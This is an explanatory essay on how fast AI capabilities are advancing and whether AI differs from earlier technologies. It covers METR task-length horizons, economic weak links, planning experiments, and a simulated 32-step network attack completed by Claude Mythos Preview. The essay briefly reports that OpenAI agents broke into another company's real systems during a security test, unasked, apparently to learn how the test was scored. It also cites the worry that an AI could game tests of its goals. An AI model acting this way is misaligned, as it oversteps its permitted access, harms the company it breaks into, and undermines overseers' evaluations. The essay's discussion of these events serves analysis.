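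These statements come from a man whose company sells AI, and they don't measure how much of the acceleration came from AI. If he is right, the returns to intelligence in AI research have been higher than he expected in 2024. In September 2026 he still thought curing most major diseases could take 5 to 10 years. The two views are compatible, because AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

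### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy in which total output *Y* depends on the output *Yᵢ* of every task *i*. In its simplest form, their formula is:

*Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ less than 1*

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra output from one task makes up for a shortage in another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if all tasks but one produced infinite output, total output would rise only to the amount produced by the remaining task.

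If σ is one half, the formula reduces to *Y = 1 ÷ Σ(1/Yᵢ)*, which also gives the overall speed of a job done in stages. Suppose a project has ten stages of 10 days each, and an AI makes one stage a thousand times faster, cutting it to about 14 minutes. The project then takes just over 90 days instead of 100, so a firm can complete 11 per cent more projects in a year. Making that stage infinitely fast would add almost nothing more. If the AI speeds up nine stages a thousandfold, the project takes about 10 days, nearly all of them spent on the tenth stage. The whole project becomes a thousand times faster only if the AI speeds up that stage by the same factor.

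Jones and Tonetti simulate how this could affect the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful.

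The figures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn in their draft that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier set of results, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. He thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists see weak links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come sooner and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The economy would double in just under six years at 13 per cent and in less than three at 30 per cent.

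Someone who accepts that weak links limit growth can still expect it to be rapid if the slow tasks speed up. People can also find new ways to do an old task, as Jones and Tonetti recognise, so a planner who can't speed up a stage may be able to replace it. For example, farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors.

Weak links offer less protection against harm. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even speed up the risks of AI, because damaging a single link can do great harm, as when someone uses AI to hack the financial system. In the ten-stage project, making one stage a thousand times faster raises output by 11 per cent, but slowing one by the same factor cuts output by 99 per cent.

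### A laboratory trial and a study of programmers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI advice helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 77 novices access to AI chatbots and left another 76 to rely on the internet. All 153 attempted a series of biology tasks that included growing cells. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is no meaningful difference.

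The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though that gap could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

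The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It can't show whether the main obstacle was poor advice, questions that beginners didn't know to ask, or a lack of manual skill. Better AI could greatly improve the advice but do less for manual skill. Because only nine people finished, the trial could also have missed a fairly large effect. Newer models are far better than the ones it tested, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do for a novice now.

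Even in programming, where no one has to wait for cells to grow, speeding up one stage has brought much smaller gains at the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's summary, and downloads showed no corresponding rise. If programmers made each release in successive stages, and AI made the coding stage 2.8 times as fast, these figures would fit coding having taken up about 36 per cent of the time before AI. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent.

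That calculation assumes that more activity means more useful code, but programmers might be making many small changes or starting projects they never finish. If so, AI has sped up useful coding by less than 180 per cent, and weak links explain less of the gap. Companies may also use AI to test and review code, which would speed up those stages. But downloads depend on what users want, and people have limited time to try new programs, no matter how many come out.

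### Delays and deadlines

Some limits apply to any planner. A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 million joules more energy than a kilogram on the ground, roughly the energy released by 8 kilograms of TNT. A better rocket wastes less fuel, but any plan for getting the kilogram there requires at least that much energy.

A planner who can't remove a physical limit may still be able to achieve their real aim. A radio signal takes between about 6 and 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on where the planets are, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover round a rock as it drives. NASA's engineers couldn't shorten the delay, so they moved some of the planning to the rovers, giving them software that detects rocks and chooses a way round them.

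Slow trials, cautious customers and missing data limit what a planner can achieve by a deadline, but they only delay a planner who can wait. Amodei points out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. Seven years of drug approval is a delay for a government planning for the next century, but it means a patient with one year to live won't get the drug in time.

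A delay that affects everyone also does little to reduce the better planner's advantage. If two companies each wait seven years for approval, medicine advances slowly, but the company that chose the better drug still has it when the wait ends.

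## How far can AI systems carry a plan today?

The best AI systems can now finish some computer tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, but they still fail at many shorter ones. Researchers have tested how long a chain of actions these systems can complete and, separately, whether they look ahead before they act.

### Timing a task

METR, a research organisation, measures each AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a task's length as the time people with the right expertise need to complete it, not the time the AI takes. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

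Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one slow worker raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. An AI agent, here a model with tools for running programs and reading the results, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

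METR next fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent when (*t* ÷ *h*)^β is a quarter, so if β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of *h*. A smaller β puts the two horizons further apart.

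The curve is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, though the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent can debug a complex system by planning a few steps, seeing what happens and planning again, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent planned 12 hours of work in advance.

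### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for later models: 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months.

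The increase surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

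To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes. The original tasks take humans between 1 second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Cotra notes that few tasks were very long, and that the human times for those were more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made the upper limit of its ability hard to estimate. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

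METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

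### Half the time and four times in five

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time doesn't make a system reliable. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, and comparing them with the 50 per cent horizons gives a clue to how agents fail.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment, like a planner whose steps all have the same chance of going wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes up this possibility. The formula would be:

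*chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)*

If an agent's chance of failing were the same for each minute of human work in a task, GPT-4, with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 minutes, would have had a 16 per cent chance of failing per minute. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, would have had about a 0.1 per cent chance per minute. Each agent's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or 0.32).

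METR's figures don't fit this rule. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the rule | 80% horizon METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
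| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

These estimates come from METR's original set of tasks. METR (2026) later re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set, which is why Lee puts GPT-5's at about 3 hours.

The reported 80 per cent horizons are all shorter than the rule predicts, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come at random moments, it would have passed all six attempts on only about one in 64 of the tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon. Its failures therefore depended largely on the task, and trying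 again would often not have helped.

METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Under the constant-failure rule, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. The real figure would probably be shorter, judging by the gap at 80 per cent. Such an agent could save a lot of work for someone who can check its results, but less for someone who has to trust them.

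### Thirty-two steps in a row

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first looking round the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

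*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AppSec Adventures' 2026 summary of the evaluation, it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second exercise, which no model had completed before.

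If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step would be enough to complete 3 attempts in 10, and a slightly higher rate of 98.4 per cent would be enough to complete 6. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could also be luck.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated network had no active defenders and no security monitoring. Clumsy steps that a defender would have noticed therefore did not set the model back. The exercise is good evidence that a model can carry out a long series of actions, but weaker evidence that it could do so while people were trying to stop it.

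### A rhyme chosen in advance

An agent could finish a long task without looking ahead, by choosing each action as it came up, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it plans. A language model writes by predicting one piece of text at a time, and it learns its own ways of doing this during training. Anthropic says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do.

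Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, words that rhymed with "grab it" were already active inside the model before it began the second line. It seems to have worked backward from the ending, whereas the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

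The activity alone might have been a side effect, so the researchers also changed the target word inside the model. The model then wrote a different line leading to the new word, The Decoder reports. This is much stronger evidence of planning because it shows that the word chosen in advance shaped the words before it.

"Rabbit" was only seven words away, though, and the evidence was thin. On Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, a team working on a follow-up complained that Anthropic had offered only one piece of evidence, from one prompt. Their paper, *What's the plan?* (2026), uses simpler methods on many models. The researchers could change which rhyme a model used, or how it answered a question, by altering its internal activity in advance. They also point out that a rhyming line needs only limited planning, and that fairly simple programs had written rhymed verse before. Language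 models can plan a short way ahead, but nobody has shown that the same process guides them through tasks that take many hours.

### Blocks under false names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, leads a group that has long doubted whether language models can plan. The group's test, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the planner must rearrange blocks into specified stacks. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests.

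*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports the group's test of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model solved 97.8 per cent of 600 Blocksworld problems, which had three to five blocks and needed plans of 2 to 16 steps. Five blocks can form only 501 sets of stacks, so an ordinary search program can check every one almost instantly.

The group then disguised the puzzle. The rules stayed the same, but the actions became "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", and the facts about the blocks became words such as "province" and "harmony". An appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the safety filter on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked the model's answer to one disguised problem as possibly dangerous. A conventional planning program would do equally well with any names, but o1-preview's score fell to 52.8 per cent with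 the disguised names and 37.3 per cent with random ones. It also did much worse on larger problems without any disguise, and the length of its reasoning didn't correspond to how much searching a problem needed.

These results suggest that o1-preview relied partly on having seen many similar puzzles. Familiarity can't fully explain its performance, because earlier models had scored zero on the version with random names. People also plan better with familiar material, as chess players do when they recognise a position, so planning and recall differ partly in degree. The scores are also weak evidence about models two years later, since METR gave the full version of o1 a horizon of 40 minutes, an eighteenth of Claude Opus 4.6's.

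### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a test that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. Agents don't have to deal with anyone else, they rarely have to limit the resources they use, and few tasks have a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

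That goes too far, because success on real tasks has also risen quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight. If failure were equally likely at every moment, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46 per cent would become 21. The actual rate for the longer tasks was 35 per cent, which again suggests that the kind of task matters more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

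The economic value of such work depends on reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and by one estimate an expert who already knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the estimates based on METR's chart would still be three or four times too long for this work.

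Agents do worst where nobody can easily check the answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

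One reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the result. When a program fails its tests, the agent can try something else, but a poor choice of research topic may not become apparent for a year.

### Away from the screen

Even during a well-defined test, AI agents can act on systems outside it. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's real systems during a security test without being told to, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

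Those systems were digital too, and there is far less evidence about physical work. When METR studied areas outside software, including self-driving cars and using a computer through its screen, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a system with a horizon of a week in programming could have a horizon of minutes in other work.

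An agent that writes software can run its program, read the error and try again within seconds, at almost no cost. But the beginners in the laboratory trial had to wait for their cells to grow, and a robot would have to wait too.

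## Is AI different in kind from earlier technologies?

An AI agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again is using its results to adjust what it does next, and machines have done that for four centuries. Around 1620 the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built an egg incubator that regulated its own heat. When it grew too warm, a liquid expanded and pushed up a column of mercury, which closed a damper and cut the fire's air supply. In 1788 Boulton and Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of heavy balls that the engine spun round a spindle. If the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outward and a linkage partly closed the steam valve, and if it slowed, the balls sank and the valve opened again.

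If a decision is just a choice of action that depends on the circumstances, Harari is wrong to claim that AI is the first technology that can make decisions, because Drebbel's damper already met that definition. He needs a more demanding definition to separate AI from the damper.

### Older things that steer

A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so each choice amounts to at most 1 bit. If it checks the room once a minute, its choices add up to at most 1,440 bits a day. A language model that picks each piece of text from a list of 100,000 selects up to 16.6 bits at a time, so it could pass the thermostat's daily total within a short paragraph. This comparison covers how many options each system has, but not how well it chooses.

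A shepherd who breeds only from the best one in ten lambs is also selecting, at about 3.3 bits per generation. Over 20 generations this adds up to about 66 bits, and may produce a kind of sheep that nobody could have designed. Engineers train AI systems in a somewhat similar way, keeping the adjustments that raise a system's score, often without knowing why they work. But the sheep makes few choices on the shepherd's behalf, while a sheepdog that is whistled to fetch the flock makes many, such as how to get round a stray ewe.

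Markets and companies select on the largest scale. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, when a source of tin dries up, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though most never learn why. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600. Over many generations of directors, it traded in cloth and tea, raised an army of about 200,000 men and came to govern much of India.

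Five tests help to compare AI with explosives and other earlier technologies. The first two are whether a technology amplifies energy and whether it uses a model. The third is whether it selects actions, meaning that what it does next depends on its circumstances. The fourth is whether it works across domains, meaning that it can take on unrelated tasks without being rebuilt. The fifth is whether it pursues aims over time, meaning that it keeps correcting its course towards an outcome.

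| | Amplifies energy | Selects actions | Uses a model | Works across domains | Pursues aims over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat or governor | Yes, by controlling a furnace or engine | Yes | No | No | Yes, for years |
| Selective breeding | No | Yes, but the breeder chooses | Only the breeder's | Partly, for any inherited trait | Yes, while breeders keep at it |
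| Chess program | No | Yes | Yes, an exact one | No | For one game |
| Market | Indirectly, through prices | Yes, through traders | Only the traders' | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes, with machines | Yes | Yes, its employees' | Yes | Yes, sometimes for centuries |
| Sheepdog | Yes, at a whistle | Yes | Probably | For a few tasks | Yes, for hours |
| Current AI agent | Only through equipment it controls | Yes | To some extent | Yes, mostly on computers | Yes, for the length of a task |

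A company passes all five tests, so AI is not alone in passing any of them. But a company's judgement and breadth come from its employees, and without them it would select nothing. Markets depend on people in the same way. An AI agent learned from text that people wrote, but it is the first artefact that can work through a long and varied list of tasks with no living brain taking part.

Computers ran payrolls and guided spacecraft decades ago, so AI isn't the first machine with many uses. But a programmer had to work out the steps for each of those earlier uses. Someone using an AI agent can describe the outcome in a sentence and leave most of the steps to the agent.

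The other differences are of degree, and earlier technologies sometimes do better than AI. A chess program has a perfect model of the board, while a language model's knowledge of the world has gaps. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for 30 years, far longer than any AI agent has worked on a task.

### Romeo and the iron filings

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared a lover with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he keeps the same aim but changes his path, climbing the wall or finding a way round it.

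A thermostat has only one way to keep a room warm, so if somebody leaves a window open, it can only keep the heating on. In 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a submarine's propellers. The torpedoes could follow a submarine through a turn, but they had no other way to find it if it fell silent. An AI agent whose first method fails will often try another, and it may find one that its user hadn't thought of.

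Harari can defend his claim if a decision means finding a course of action that nobody specified in advance. The torpedo made no decisions in this sense, because its designers had chosen every response it could make. Very few earlier machines did. Chess programs were an exception, but they could make such decisions only within the game.

A stronger explosive or a faster engine gives its owner more of what he bought it for, but an AI that is better at achieving goals may pursue goals other than its owner's. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI could game any simple test engineers have of what it is pursuing. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which took skill but was not something anyone had asked them to do.

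A company can be responsible for its AI system even if the system makes choices. In English law, the keeper of a dog that kills a neighbour's sheep generally has to pay, and no court needs to settle whether the dog is an agent. The usual argument against saying that AI makes choices is that people build these systems, start them, pay for the chips and can switch them off. A company might also find it convenient to say that its AI acted by itself. Both are good reasons to keep the company responsible. Calling AI a tool, as Margaryan does, is a reasonable way to say who should answer for it, but it is less useful for predicting what the system will do.

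### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the important comparison for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They use it to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. Their argument depends largely on how long even a capable technology takes to change anything.

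Power companies were selling electricity by 1882. Many factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had stood and used it to turn the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, a change that a better motor would not have sped up much.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies build it into products, such as code editors. Some people adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. Each stage has its own delays. He contrasted the headline that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text and pictures, with estimates that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours,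 or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. He put the gain in productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made people about a quarter more productive during those minutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that releasing a product doesn't mean people will use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors were using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

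They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. O'Reilly reports that this figure was for free accounts, and that the figure for paying customers was below 7 per cent. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. The low use was therefore partly due to a fault in the product, which OpenAI fixed with a single update, and not only to people's slowness in changing their habits. Other delays will be harder to remove, such as those caused by a hospital's rules on liability, which a chatbot update can't change.

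Evidence from the job market mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. A decade later, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. Chollet's point is weaker than it sounds, because an occupation can lose half its tasks and half its workers while still including something that AI can't do.

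Slow adoption is also weak evidence about what kind of thing people are adopting. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In 1820, for example, some 5,000 years after writing was invented, only about one adult in eight could read, yet hardly anyone would call writing just another useful tool.

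Scott Alexander disputes the prediction itself. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor still think the main obstacles lie outside the system, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs.

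Those outside obstacles are probably weakest inside an AI company. When its researchers build a better research assistant, they can start using it the next day, without waiting for a customer's legal review. So AI could already be speeding up AI research, as Amodei reports, while hospitals and factories change slowly. It would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if the resulting systems also shortened the later stages, for example by requiring less training, supervision and reorganisation from the firms that use them.

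### Libraries, markets and large models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think large models, which produce text, pictures or video, have more in common with print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject comparisons with electricity or a mind. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains the term "cultural technology". Culture passes from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Writing and printing changed how it passes, and he thinks language models do too.

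On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people AI companies paid to rate the chatbot's answers.

Like markets, large models compress information. A price sums up a vast number of facts about mines, factories and customers but leaves out nearly all the detail, and a large model does much the same with text. The missing detail can matter a great deal, as it did before 2008, when central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building up. Large models are trained to be accurate on average, so Farrell and colleagues expect them to do worst in situations that were rare in their training data or are entirely new. Consistent with this, o1-preview had trouble with a familiar puzzle after researchers changed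 the names in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market to make nearly the opposite point, since it predicts well without resembling a brain. If they are right, a language model could work like a market and still be intelligent.

The comparison with libraries fits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent can do things a library catalogue cannot, such as break into another company's computers. Companies now also reward models for solving problems in programming and mathematics, so a model can discover, by trial and error, methods that may not appear in the text it learned from. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that simply making large models bigger would not turn them into intelligent agents, but they allowed that some other kind of artificial system might one day match the abilities of a brain.

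Farrell and Shalizi kept to this view a year later in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they say it is a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They point out that people have long talked about nations, bureaucracies and markets as if they had intentions. This is a fair warning, but much of their claim depends on the word "self-motivated". An agent that works on a task for days needs an aim, but that aim can come from its user.

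### Acting without understanding

The philosopher Luciano Floridi believes AI systems act but don't think. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He compares AI systems with a sea wave, which changes the beach but can't learn to change it better. ChatGPT can improve, because its makers train it on its own results, but in his view it doesn't understand anything it writes. People used to meet this sort of agency only in animals, or imagine it in gods and spirits.

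Floridi based this view on ChatGPT's uneven performance in January 2023. It wrote a summary of the *Divine Comedy* that he thought better than a mediocre student's, but it failed to name Laura's mother's only daughter. He noted that such mistakes tend to disappear once people have found them. Newer systems rarely make this one, so mistakes of this kind now support his view much less.

Floridi's account is most useful in law and engineering. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agency it has. A regulator can then ask what a system can do and who is in charge of it, without waiting for a theory of understanding.

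In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, Carrigan (2023) objects that ChatGPT did not direct its own improvement. He describes its development as a hugely expensive engineering exercise that firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitored and directed. Firms still train and monitor their systems, but an AI agent may now take thousands of actions before anyone looks at its work, so Carrigan's description fits how these systems are trained better than how they are used.

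### Would they bet differently?

One way to test whether two people disagree about more than a word is to look for an event they would bet on differently. Floridi and Yudkowsky would struggle to find one, because they define intelligence differently. Yudkowsky counts anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, while Floridi also requires understanding. They could watch an agent repair a program, agree about every step it took and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Similarly, Floridi could call a system an agent and Margaryan could deny that it is one, even if they agree about what it does, because only her definition requires intention.

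The word "normal" is also disputed. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the advanced AI Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be nearly as general as a human mind, so it is odd to call it normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say "AI as Technology" would have been an ideal title, but they feared it wouldn't convey their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

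People disagree about whether today's large models plan or mostly recombine what others have written. Experiments can help settle this. For example, researchers can disguise a puzzle or change a word inside a model and see what it writes next. Surveys and records of use can show how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor find it surreal that the two sides disagree even about this, and that each seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes in.

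Alexander's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is mainly about the future. When his colleagues asked what the world would look like in 2027, the two said it would look much as it did in 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they said, such forecasts make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. That makes their view harder to test over the long run, though they are working on measurements that could show when AI agents become able to transform a field.

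They also point to a forecast made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded. This is only one forecast, but it suggests that Alexander could be right about what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about how it will affect society.

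### How much is AI like the bomb?

Many leading AI researchers signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, takes the nuclear comparison further. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material. It also argues that rival powers will deter one another, because if one country seemed about to gain dominance through AI, others could sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction,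 the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear war.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works best for materials, because both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this similarity in *AI and the A-bomb*, although they are critical of the comparison. They estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between those two countries could cover most of it.

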